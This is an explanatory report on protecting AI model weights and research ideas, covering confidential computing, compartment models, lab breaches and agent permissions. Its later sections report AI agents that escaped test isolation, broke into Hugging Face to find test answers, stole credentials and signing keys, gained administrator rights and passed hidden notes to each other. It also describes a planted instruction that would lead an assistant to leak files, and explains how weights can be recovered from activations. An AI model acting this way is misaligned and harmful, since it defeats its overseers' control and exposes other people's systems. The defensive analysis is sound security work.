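| Holds the file | Nothing, unless the file stays encrypted | Everything |

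An interface for sampling can reveal much more than the text. If a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, the chosen token takes up about two bytes, while the probabilities of all 100,000 take up 200,000 bytes. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a field-wide agenda based on the views of more than 20 experts, suggests returning only the few most likely tokens, withholding the model's intermediate reasoning and adding random noise. These measures would make it harder to train an imitation on the answers, but the agenda describes preventing imitation as an open problem for many uses.

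Offering fine-tuning through an interface keeps users from copying the weights but doesn't protect the model's safety training. Gekker and colleagues cite research in which relatively few training examples removed a model's safeguards and left its abilities intact. The developer should therefore treat the altered model as a new resource, with its own list of people who may run it.

Activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text, can reveal the weights. A typical step in a layer multiplies a list of numbers x by a table of weights W to produce a new list, y = Wx. If both lists contain 16,384 numbers, someone who records x and y for 16,384 sufficiently different tokens can solve for every entry in W, at least approximately. The recordings take up twice as much space as W, so this doesn't get around an egress limit. But a researcher with unlimited access to raw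 activations effectively has access to much of the model.

A researcher may want to switch off one component of a model to see what the model can no longer do. The interface can make this edit on a temporary copy without showing her any weights. But if she can set every weight in a matrix except one to zero and read the activations going into and out of it, she can calculate the remaining weight by dividing the output by the input.

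Few people need a readable copy of the weights. The operations team can move and back up an encrypted copy without the key.

### How confidential computing works

An interface restricts the people who use it, but an administrator of the server behind it can usually read the weights from the server's memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by running the model in a trusted execution environment, which the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. On current AI servers, this environment consists of a protected virtual machine, which runs on the main processor, and the AI chips assigned to that virtual machine.

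1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the encrypted file to the server. The key stays in a separate key service.
2. The server starts the protected virtual machine, and the processor computes a digest, or short fingerprint, of the software. In *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of such machines, the digest covers everything from the firmware and operating system to the program that runs the model.
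3. The processor signs the digest with a key that traces back to its manufacturer. The AI chip provides a signed report on its own configuration. Together, these reports are the attestation.
4. A verification service compares the reports with a list of approved values. If they match, the key service releases the key. NVIDIA describes this check as typically a one-time event at start-up, so it doesn't slow down individual requests.
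5. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected environment and runs the model. Data moving between the processor and the AI chips stays encrypted.
6. The program encrypts the answer before sending it out, and the user's computer decrypts it.

Suppose an engineer changes the program to send the weights to her own account. The changed program has a different digest, so the key service withholds the key and she can steal only an encrypted file. But if someone adds the new digest to the approved list, the theft succeeds. Attestation proves which code the machine loaded, not that the code is correct, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one chipmaker's version.

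### Who can still reach the weights

Confidential computing mainly protects against the people who run the machines. Under the trust model in *AMD SEV-SNP*, the developer doesn't have to trust cloud employees who control the host software, or technicians who handle the hardware while it isn't running. The developer still has to trust the chipmaker, and has to trust whoever houses the running machine not to attack it physically. That is usually the same cloud company that controls the host software, so the developer still relies on the company for physical security, even though it doesn't have to trust the company's administrators.

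The developer's own staff can still reach the weights if they sign code, maintain the approved list or control the keys. In the earlier example, code review and signing left 60 people who could each take the weights without help: 40 readers, 15 administrators and five who ran the build system. If the readers switch to an interface and the administrators can see only encrypted data, the five who run the build system remain. If another six people can change the approved list or release a key by hand, the total is 11. Requiring two people for each of these actions would reduce it to zero. This assumes that no administrator can open a running machine.

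Confidential computing could also make it safer to run a model on another organisation's machines. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes a separation between the roles of model owner, data owner and compute provider. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA also promises to protect models on a customer's premises, where the customer's administrators could otherwise copy the weights. But a customer who wants the weights also has physical access to the hardware, so this is where the developer has the least reason to assume that nobody will tamper with it.

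### What current AI chips lack

Current AI chips don't fully meet the requirements that Thiergart and colleagues set. Each chip would have an identity built in during manufacturing, run only signed code, and block the host processor from its memory before decrypting anything. It would also resist tampering, perhaps by erasing its sensitive data. Chip designers have to include these features before production, so developers need to negotiate them years in advance.

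NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still rely on the host processor to isolate their memory and verify code, so a flaw in an Intel or AMD processor could expose weights on an NVIDIA chip. Thiergart and colleagues want the AI chip to enforce its own isolation, even if an attacker controls the host. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's current system, describes it as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

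Vendors' threat models also exclude physical attacks, although researchers have shown that such attacks are practical. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which an attacker inserts a device between a server's memory modules and their slots. Both work because the processor always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same text, and an attacker can use the repetitions to work out secrets. If one of those secrets is the key that signs attestation reports, the attacker can forge a report for an unprotected machine and use it to obtain the key to the weights. Fixing this weakness in the encryption requires new hardware.

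These attacks require physical access to the machine, so a guarded data centre is safer than a customer's server room. A bribed technician could still carry one out in either place, so encrypted chips don't replace the escorts and two-person rule in the SL5 design.

Permitted operations can also leak data when combined. Suppose a chip is allowed to copy a block of weights into working memory and to send the contents of working memory to the host. A model needs the first operation to run and the second to deliver its answers. An attacker who controls the order of commands could combine the two operations to export the model block by block. Thiergart and colleagues find no mechanism in current chips that prevents this.

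Thiergart and colleagues see promise in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the chip's firmware checks that operations follow an approved sequence. Alternatively, a developer could merge small operations into larger programs, called fused kernels, and verify that these can't leak data separately or together. This doesn't require the chipmaker's help, but it makes the software harder to write. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether either approach is feasible for training, fine-tuning and interpretability.

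### A device built only to hold and run weights

Gekker and colleagues propose a secure weight module, a new device that would store the weights and do all computation on them inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. Its only connection to the outside would be a minimal interface for running the model and perhaps a few other functions. It would have no operating system or other general-purpose software, which would give attackers less to exploit and might make it possible to prove mathematically that key protections hold.

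The module would keep the weights in a write-once store. Fixed pathways would connect this store to a separate working memory, so no sequence of commands could copy the weights there. An independent monitor would check that the chip performed only valid operations. If this worked, the module would no longer depend on the host processor, and permitted operations could no longer combine to export the weights.

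Nobody has built such a module yet. Leading firms estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop hardware that resists tampering by a state, and Gekker and colleagues think the complete module is probably several years from production. They suggest aiming for a slowdown of less than 10 percent. Their experts ranked the module eighth in importance and confidential computing fourth, but neither made their list of the ten most cost-effective priorities.

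A device that can only run a finished model would suit a government office better than a research lab, because researchers would still have to train and fine-tune the model on other chips, and a thief could target those copies. Someone also has to generate, hold and replace the module's keys. Gekker and colleagues want developers to settle this early, because the hardware vendor manages the keys by default in current systems.

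### The cost in speed

The newest measurements cover NVIDIA's B200 chip. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models on the same server with confidential computing on and off. Turning it on reduced output speed by about 1 to 3 percent with well-configured software and by 30 to 40 percent with standard software.

Much of the avoidable slowdown comes from small exchanges between the processor and the AI chip. Each command takes about 12 microseconds longer with the protection on, and one step of text generation can involve more than 180 commands. In a synthetic test, bundling these commands reduced the slowdown from 141 percent to 4 percent.

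Training on eight chips lost 10 to 13 percent of its speed because the chips had to encrypt the data they exchanged. If a 90-day training run slowed by the same amount, it would take about 10 to 13 days longer. But Asad and Grunseid tested only one server, and a large run uses many. They work at Confidential.ai and assumed the protection works, so independent tests of both speed and security would be useful.

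Confidential computing seems to slow older chips more. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested two models on a single H100. Users waited 22 to 28 percent longer for the first token, and total output fell by 15 percent for the smaller model and 17.5 percent for the larger one. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that overhead on the H200 is high for short inputs and small batches but falls as they grow. A researcher running small experiments may therefore notice the slowdown more than customers of a busy public service do.

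An overhead of a few percent seems reasonable for protecting a model in use. The overhead is harder to accept for training, which may be one reason current projects focus on running finished models.

### An interpretability team behind a narrow exit

Suppose an interpretability team wants to find out whether a model internally registers that a statement is false, even when its answer says the statement is true. The team has a million tokens of test text and needs the activations from every layer. The model is hypothetical, with 100 layers that each produce 16,384 numbers per token, at two bytes per number. One token therefore produces

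100 × 16,384 × 2 bytes ≈ 3.3 megabytes.

The activations for the whole text total about 3.3 terabytes, more than the two-terabyte model. If the enclave's exit allows 1 megabit per second, the activations for one token take 26 seconds to leave, and the full set takes 303 days.

Exporting the activations in a day would require raising the limit on outbound bandwidth to about 300 megabits per second. That would defeat the limit's purpose, because a thief could then take the whole model in under 15 hours. Filtering the outbound data probably wouldn't help much, because activations and weights are both long lists of numbers and a thief could disguise weights as activations.

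The team can instead analyse the activations inside the enclave, following Thiergart and colleagues' suggestion to process outputs there and export only what is needed. It writes a program that runs the text through the model and trains a probe for each layer, which is a simple classifier that uses the layer's activations to predict whether a statement is false. The developer tests and signs the program before running it. Moving large amounts of data is much easier inside the enclave. At the roughly 10 gigabytes per second that Asad and Grunseid measured between one protected chip and its host, all 3.3 terabytes could move in under six minutes.

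The program then exports one accuracy score per layer, a few hundred bytes in total. If the team also wants the 100 probes, it must export 3.3 megabytes (about 16,384 numbers per probe), which takes 26 seconds.

The enclave's ban on interactive coding slows this work. If each approval takes two days, approving ten successive versions of a program takes 20 days. The developer could reduce the delay by approving a general program that accepts the text, layers and labels as settings, so that only a new kind of analysis needs another review. This program would have to limit its settings and results, because a researcher who could choose any input and read any activation precisely could start solving for the weights. The team could also develop its method on a less sensitive model outside the enclave.

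If a reviewer misses malicious code, the narrow exit still protects the model, which would take 185 days to leave.

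## Guarding source code and research ideas

Egress limits protect weights because the files are so large, but a memo describing how to train the model cheaply may take up only 6 kilobytes. At a limit of 1 megabit per second, a terabyte takes 93 days to transfer. Delaying the memo that long would require a limit of about one bit every three minutes.

A developer can also keep weights on servers and off laptops, which RAND expects from SL2 upward. Ideas are harder to confine because a training recipe may exist in code, a design document, a chat thread and the memories of the people who developed it. A thief needs only one of these, and each requires a different defence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think completely isolating insights may be infeasible.

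They also found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is hard to steal in a conversation, but someone could have leaked the attention mechanism, the idea behind today's language models, in a phone call. Even short secrets can be very valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research showing that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival one year behind who stole the missing insights could get the same result with about a third of the computing power it would otherwise need.

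A developer can't stop a short message from leaving, so it has to limit how many people and systems have access to each idea.

### Bell-LaPadula: no reading up, no writing down

An ordinary permission list controls who may open a file but not what they do with its contents. An engineer with permission to read a secret design can paste it into a document that the whole company can open. In the 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, working on secure computers for the US Air Force, developed a model that controls where information may flow.

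Every file has a label, which consists of a sensitivity level and a set of project names. Every working session has one too. One label *dominates* another if its level is at least as high and its set includes all the other's projects. The model then has two main rules:

- *No reading up:* a session may read a file only if the session's label dominates the file's.
- *No writing down:* a session may write to a file only if the file's label dominates the session's.

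Suppose a developer has two secret projects. Cedar is a cheaper way to train models, and Birch is a new architecture. Both use a shared code library labeled "Internal", with no project name.

| Label of the session | Cedar files | Birch files | Shared library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | No reading | No reading | Read and write |
| Secret, Cedar | Read and write | No access | Read only |
| Secret, Cedar and Birch | Read only | Read only | Read only |

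An engineer in a Cedar session can use the library but can't change it, because a change could carry Cedar's secrets to everyone else. If she finds a bug in the library, she has to fix it in an Internal session, where she can't open Cedar's files. She will still remember what they contain. But unlike an ordinary permission list, these rules stop malicious software in her Cedar session from copying the files into the library, even though the software has all her permissions.

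Someone cleared for both projects can read both in one session, but can write only to files that require both clearances. As these files accumulate, fewer colleagues can read the company's work, so the company needs trusted reviewers who can release some of it under a lower label. Reviewing is difficult because even a small change can reveal a research idea. If Cedar depends on an unusual number format, a 20-line patch that adds the format to the library gives the Birch team a clue about Cedar.

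### Brewer-Nash: what someone has read limits what they may read next

In 1989 David Brewer and Michael Nash proposed an access rule for consultants whose clients compete with each other. Unlike Bell and LaPadula's labels, the rule depends on what a person has already read. A consultant may start with either of two competing clients, but once he reads one client's confidential files, the system blocks his access to the other's.

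A developer could treat Cedar and Birch as competing clients. A new researcher who has read nothing may open either project. Once she opens a Cedar file, she loses access to Birch. She can still read the library, but she can write only to Cedar's files, because a colleague on Birch might read anything she added to the library.

This rule suits ideas well because people can't unlearn what they have read. One compromised researcher can reveal only one of the projects covered by the rule, so a rival who wanted five such projects would have to compromise at least five people. With labels, one person cleared for all five could reveal them all. But Brewer and Nash's rule alone would let a spy choose any project, so the developer still needs a list of who may join each one. The rule also doesn't work for a research director who has to compare Cedar with Birch.

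Both models govern only computer systems, so an engineer could obey every rule and still describe Cedar to a friend over lunch. Protecting ideas therefore also requires restrictions on people, rooms and conversations.

### How RAND studied the theft of ideas

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues tried to cover all of these routes. In May 2025 they held a two-day workshop in San Francisco, which ten experts attended in person, and another ten contributed separately. The researchers also held eight 45-minute interviews. The experts judged which attacks each class of attacker could carry out and how well the proposed defences would work. The researchers then compared the two sets of judgements to find levels that were too weak or too strong.

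Of the 44 attack vectors identified, 38 come from RAND's earlier work on model weights. The six new ones are surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, knowledge held by former employees, elicitation, and poisoned training data that makes a model leak secrets later. Elicitation means drawing information out of someone in a seemingly innocent conversation. It works well on researchers because they are used to discussing their work at conferences and may not know which details are secret.

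The participants treated attacks on people as the highest priority. They thought, for example, that even an amateur could exploit a former employee's knowledge, because this requires no technical skill. A former employee may not realise that something he knows is a company secret.

These are expert opinions, and the study didn't measure how often such attacks succeed. Most participants worked in security, and RAND lists only one with expertise in AI research. The study is probably more reliable on threats than on how researchers would work under the proposed rules, which its experts disagreed about. It also leaves each developer to decide what level of protection each insight should get.

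### One researcher's question at five security levels

RAND's appendix on compartments describes a fictional researcher, Dr Chen, who decides what data her company should collect. Another team has developed a recipe that trains models with much less computing power. Chen needs to know how well the recipe works with different mixtures of data, but doesn't need the recipe itself.

The five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, change both how a researcher gets an answer from a colleague and what a thief could learn by taking over her account. Without compartments or basic security, the colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop.

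| Level | How Dr Chen gets her answer | What a thief could read from her account |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | She opens the other team's repository and reads the whole recipe | Every team's insights |
| ISL2 | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary | Her team's files and anything others have sent her |
| ISL3 | The recipe's compartment owner approves a summary that omits the techniques | Her own compartment and the summary |
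| ISL4 | Two authorised people approve the summary, and her copy contains a hidden marker | Her own compartment and a traceable copy of the summary |
| ISL5 | She asks through an office that doesn't handle technical content, and staff deliver the summary on a drive | Her own compartment and the summary, with no network connection to any other |

At ISL2, only habit keeps sensitive research compartmentalized. Managers share it with the teams that need it, but nothing stops a helpful colleague from sending the full recipe to someone else. ISL2 is still much more secure than ISL1, where an attacker can open every repository with one stolen account.

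At ISL3, software enforces what was previously a habit. Each compartment has a codeword, a list of named members and its own confidentiality agreement. Attribute-based access control checks those lists, and behaviour analytics looks for unusual activity, such as one person requesting material from several compartments. One of RAND's summary tables puts the membership lists at ISL2, but the detailed appendices introduce them at ISL3.

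ISL3 also bans personal devices and USB drives for sensitive research and restricts screenshots and copying to other applications. The copying restriction might have stopped Linwei Ding from pasting Google's files into Apple's Notes.

At ISL4, each compartment has separate encryption keys, so someone who takes over one compartment's servers can't decrypt another's files. Accessing the most sensitive insights requires two people. The operating system tracks copies of secret files and blocks people from saving them in unapproved places. This closely resembles Bell and LaPadula's ban on writing information to a lower security level, but the system can allow exceptions and log them.

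A developer at ISL4 can also plant small differences in each person's copy of a document to find out who leaked it. Eight details that can each take two harmless forms give 256 distinct copies. This works well if the thief passes on the document itself, but much less well if he explains the idea in his own words. Two people who compare their copies can also find the differences.

RAND's ISL5 resembles Brewer and Nash's rule in that staff in the most sensitive compartments may belong to only one at a time. Moving to another requires a formal review and sometimes a waiting period. The waiting period makes a person's knowledge less current but doesn't erase it, so it protects techniques better if rivals will soon discover them anyway than if they will stay valuable for years. RAND also calls for separate suppliers and a ban on remote work, and possibly for on-site housing.

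RAND claims that at ISL4 even full control of the servers in Dr Chen's compartment would reveal nothing about the recipe. This is a little too strong, because her summary is stored there. A thief who read in it that the recipe works best with a large share of computer code in the data would learn something about the method. Ten such answers might reveal much more. Monitoring software can count the requests, but someone who understands the recipe has to judge how much the answers reveal together.

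Compartments also lose much of their value when the same people belong to all of them. Suppose a company has five compartments. Bribing one employee exposes only one compartment if nobody belongs to more than one, but if the same eight executives and system administrators belong to all five, bribing any of them exposes all five. The executives may not need such wide access. They could decide which projects to fund by comparing how much computing power each saves, without knowing how.

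### OpenAI's shared repository and "information tenting"

OpenAI has used both wide sharing and strict secrecy. In November 2026 NDTV carried a Reuters investigation in which five people familiar with the company said that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, or monorepo, and that anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on the code-hosting service GitHub and the workplace chat service Slack.

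A shared repository lets an engineer improve a library and update every program that uses it at the same time. But if everyone with access can read all of it, the repository is effectively one large compartment. Reuters notes that its size and complexity may once have deterred attackers, who can now have AI agents search it. The Hacktron researchers reached this repository in July 2026.

OpenAI has also divided some of its research by project. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, describes "information tenting", under which employees can access only the projects they are cleared for. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model under the codename "Strawberry", team members could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. This policy restricts conversations, which Bell and LaPadula's rules and Brewer and Nash's rules cannot do.

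OpenAI told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said its monorepo does not contain all of its code and leaves out critical details of its models, including their weights. OpenAI and one of Reuters' sources also said the company had restricted access to sensitive research.

The former employees' complaints and OpenAI's reply can both be true. On this evidence, the tented projects have some features of ISL3, though outsiders can't tell whether software enforces the boundaries. The monorepo resembles ISL1 for everyone who can read it. This may be adequate if the monorepo contains only routine code, but someone has to recognise a valuable insight before moving it to a protected repository, which is difficult when the insight may be a few lines in an ordinary data-processing program.

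OpenAI has reportedly begun to address these problems. One of Reuters' sources said that in August a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on security infrastructure. Those engineers could review the monorepo for valuable methods as well as security flaws.

### Secrets in workplace chat

A hacker broke into an internal OpenAI discussion forum early in 2023, according to OODA Loop's *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too* (2024), which reproduces part of a New York Times report. The hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from employees' discussions but didn't enter the systems where the company builds and stores its models. According to the Reuters report, the stolen details concerned GPT-4, and OpenAI said that the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company.

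If OpenAI's account is correct, the break-in was limited in scale. But any employee could have read the same discussions, so an attacker might have needed to steal only one ordinary account. Need-to-know sharing at ISL2 would have kept sensitive design details out of those discussions.

OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 that its internal forum had been hacked, but did not inform the public or the FBI. Its executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who then worked there, warned board members that the company was doing too little to stop China from stealing its secrets. Jackson (2024) reports in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* that OpenAI disputed his description of its security and said it had fixed the underlying problem.

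Internal messages were still exposed three years later. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that independent researchers found bugs that let them view OpenAI employees' communications. The researchers said the company initially disregarded their findings.

Anthropic had a similar problem in October 2026. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* describes how Cathedral, a security start-up, tested Anthropic's defences through a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Its human researchers failed for several days, but its AI agents then found a way in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and Slack messages. Some of those messages were about Anthropic's advanced models, according to Inc. Russia's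 summary of a Washington Post report.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had gained access to a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, and to some customers' and partners' contact details. It said its own monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum.

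Anthropic said that Cathedral didn't reach its source code or weights, but that doesn't show how much the Slack messages revealed about research methods. RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили захист за 12 годин* reports that a developer who resigned from Anthropic in September had criticised the company's use of ordinary services such as Slack for critical work. Cathedral sells security services, so it had a commercial reason to make the incident sound serious. But Alex Stamos, the security chief at another AI company, reviewed Cathedral's findings and called them serious.

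Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list suppliers of collaboration tools among the routes an attacker could take to research insights. A supplier's software may have permission to read messages from many teams, so a flaw in it can expose several compartments at once. The developer should include such programs, along with its employees, when it counts who has effective access. The developer can also delete old discussions to limit what an intruder could read. If a company has kept four years of messages, switching to deletion after 90 days reduces the readable material by about 94 percent, though researchers lose a record of why they made past decisions.

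OpenAI then announced on 3 November that researchers from the same start-up, Cathedral, would test its defences, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*.

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

A thief who can listen to a lab's staff discuss their research may not need its files. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of hiding it, on 9 October. He faces an unproven charge of illegally intercepting conversations, and his lawyer denies any foreign involvement, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026).

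Kanchwala (2026), in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device In OpenAI Executive Conference*, gives more details from the complaint. Executives used the room to discuss research, product plans and dealings with governments, and Alfozan had no authority to enter it. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed the device around 28 September. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan returned on 5 October and appeared to look behind the television, and that security staff found a similar recorder in his bag that day.

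OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. Even if that is right, a recorder in this room could have captured ideas from several compartments, because executives discuss many projects there. Two days of speech, compressed to 16 kilobits per second, would take about 350 megabytes and fit easily on a small memory card.

RAND's ISL4 measures against this kind of attack include biometric checks at the door, a ban on outside devices, searches at the exit and sensors that detect radio signals. The sensors would miss a recorder that only saves to a card, and soundproof walls don't help against a device already inside the room. A physical search before each sensitive meeting would be a cheap addition.

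## AI agents that hold access

Compartments keep most employees away from most projects, but an AI agent may work for several teams in one morning. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, and it needs access to run commands and to read and change files. Developers now use agents for much of their own work. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. OpenAI's monitoring system reviews tens of millions of interactions with its internal coding agents, according to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*.

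### Why agents strain all three designs

An agent usually acts under the account of the engineer who started it, or under a service account that many programs share. The log shows the engineer's name whether she or the agent used her account to open a file, and for a service account it shows only that one of perhaps thousands of jobs opened it. A hardware key adds little, because an agent can't touch one. If the engineer touches her key at six and leaves the agent running overnight, the touch confirms only that she was there at six.

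Two-party authorization also gets weaker if an agent is allowed to give the second approval. Two agents running the same model have the same weaknesses, so text that misleads one will probably mislead the other.

Rules about location don't separate an agent's good requests from its bad ones. An agent runs on a server inside the company's approved network, so a rule that refuses outside requests lets it through. A thousand copies can run at once, so an alarm that goes off when one account is active in two places is no use. A boundary around the data still helps, provided no service the agent can reach is able to send data across it.

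Behaviour analytics needs a baseline, and agents don't have a stable one. An agent may read 3,000 files in one hour to find a bug, then only three in the next. When the developer installs a newer model, every agent's behaviour may change overnight, which makes both its history and its peer group poor guides to what is normal.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes what can go wrong when a program has rights that its users lack. Customers of Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler could write debugging notes to a file that the customer named. It also kept statistics on its own use, so the operating system let it write to any file in its home directory, where Tymshare also kept its billing records. When one customer named the billing file for the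 notes, the operating system checked the compiler's rights and let it overwrite the bills.

Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Making the compiler refuse every file in that directory would have blocked some users who had good reason to write there, and a list of forbidden names would have needed updating with each new sensitive file. Tymshare then let programs choose which authority to use for each request. This would have protected the billing records, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities.

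Hardy preferred *capabilities*, which are references that identify a file and carry permission to use it. The customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file but can't give it one for the billing file, because he doesn't have one.

An internal assistant that can search every project creates the same problem, and RAND names it as a risk. Suppose a developer's assistant can read the files of Cedar, the cheaper way to train models, and Birch, the new architecture. A Birch engineer asks how other teams have reduced their training costs. The assistant searches Cedar's files under its own account and summarises what it finds, so she learns part of Cedar's method without trying to. The server would have refused her own account because she isn't on Cedar's membership list, but it checked only the assistant's account.

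The system should therefore check the engineer's permissions before any search results reach the model. Telling the assistant not to reveal Cedar's secrets is much weaker, because the secrets are already in its input.

This permission check doesn't stop someone from planting instructions. A spy on the Birch team might leave a note in a shared document telling any assistant that reads it to copy Cedar's results into a public folder. A language model receives its instructions and its data as the same kind of text, so it may obey the note. If a Cedar engineer's assistant reads it, the check will let that assistant open Cedar's files because it is entitled to, so the developer also has to limit where the assistant can write.

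### Permission for one task

A developer could let each agent inherit all its user's rights. That would keep the Birch engineer's assistant out of Cedar, but it would also give the agent everything else she can reach, for as long as she stays signed in. A safer design gives the agent a short-lived permission for a single task, containing only the overlap between what the user holds and what the task needs:

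agent's rights = user's rights ∩ task's needs.

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to repair a failing test. She can read 60 code repositories, and the task concerns two of them.

| Permission | She holds it | The task needs it | The agent gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the two repositories | Yes | Yes | Yes, for two hours |
| Propose a change to one of them | Yes | Yes | Yes, for two hours |
| Read the other 58 repositories | Yes | No | No |
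| Load model checkpoints | Yes | No | No |
| Read another team's test logs | No | Yes | No |

The agent can't load a checkpoint even though the engineer can, so a planted instruction can't make it leak one. It also can't read the other team's logs, although they would help, because the engineer isn't allowed to read them. It has to stop and tell her that it needs the logs, and she can ask the other team.

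An agent that inherited her rights for an eight-hour day would have 480 repository-hours of access, because it could read 60 repositories the whole time. The narrower permission gives it four repository-hours, 1/120 as much.

Deciding what access a task needs is the hard part. An agent that writes its own list of permissions may ask for too much, and an engineer who has to approve 30 lists a day will soon stop reading them. Fixed templates could cover common jobs such as repairing a test, though unusual jobs would still need some thought. If the agent passes part of its work to a second agent, the second should get no more access than the first has. The log should record both agents and the engineer.

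### OpenAI's July 2026 incident

An agent with narrow permissions can still do a lot of harm if it can break the service that enforces them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their isolated test environment. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents had no direct internet connection, but they could reach a shared service that supplied software packages and did have one. They escaped their isolation by exploiting flaws in this service. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, because they expected to find the answers to their tests there.

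OpenAI describes the agents' activity on its own systems separately and says this activity didn't contribute to the Hugging Face breach. On 19 July, agents took credentials from a compromised machine and used them to read 956 stored secrets, the keys and passwords programs use to sign in to other systems. The secrets included credentials for OpenAI's security sensors, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported. Agents gained administrator rights over a research cluster the same day.

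The shared package service undid much of the isolation. Many research jobs used a single credential for it, and in May agents began using that credential to leave notes for each other, without exploiting any flaw. This let jobs that OpenAI meant to keep apart communicate. In late June, agents found a flaw that let them use the same credential to gain administrator rights. Any job with the credential and a connection to the service could therefore have used the flaw to take control of the service, so a count of effective access would have had to include every such job.

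The incident also shows the danger of credentials that last too long. On 9 July the service issued tokens valid for a year to agents that hadn't signed in. On 13 July agents stole the signing key the service uses to mark tokens as genuine. Six days later, agents running a different model found key material left over from the earlier activity and made themselves new administrator tokens. Shorter-lived tokens wouldn't have stopped them, because anyone with a valid signing key can keep making new ones. OpenAI needed to replace the key or keep it in hardware that wouldn't release it.

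Access to the 956 secrets is a problem of least privilege. If each research job needed three secrets and could read only those three, an intruder would have to take over at least 319 jobs to collect them all.

OpenAI seems to have had stricter rules for its staff than for the agents, many of whose jobs shared one credential. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, a summary of an earlier OpenAI account, describes a tool called AccessManager that gave researchers and developers "time-bound, least-privilege access".

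### Which reforms are in place

OpenAI's first repair failed within days. On 5 and 6 July, the company removed the shared credential from new research jobs and closed the known route to administrator rights. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again on 8 July through the rebuilt service. The repair had left the jobs sharing a service with a connection to the outside.

After 19 July, OpenAI removed the package service from the affected research environment altogether. By 28 July, it had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the intrusion and restricted researchers' access to it (OpenAI, 2026). In August, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra, its next model, wherever that work didn't yet meet stricter security rules.

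Two OpenAI statements from August 2026, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, describe the broader reforms.

| Reform | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| Remove vulnerable shared services and reduce standing privileges | Done by 18 August, with no figures |
| Isolate jobs that run code written by models | Required by 18 August, but many jobs were still waiting to move |
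| Keep high-risk jobs off the internet | More controls in place by 18 August; further restrictions under way on 26 August |
| Tighten access to model weights | Under way on 26 August |
| Build a tool to stop any evaluation across the company | In development on 26 August |

The technical report lists the reforms under the heading "Changes made", which can make them sound more complete than they were, because much of the text below describes work in progress. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives a clearer sign of progress. The company restarted its large paused training run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but was still holding back some smaller runs on 1 September.

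Later that month, a model in training exploited a configuration error to get past the new network isolation and reach the live internet, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This time, monitoring software flagged the activity within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

### Monitoring OpenAI's coding agents

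OpenAI described its monitoring of internal coding agents in March 2026. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews the agents' tool use and written reasoning after each session ends and sends suspicious cases to people. Because the review starts after the session, it can't stop a theft during it, although *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* calls the system "real-time".

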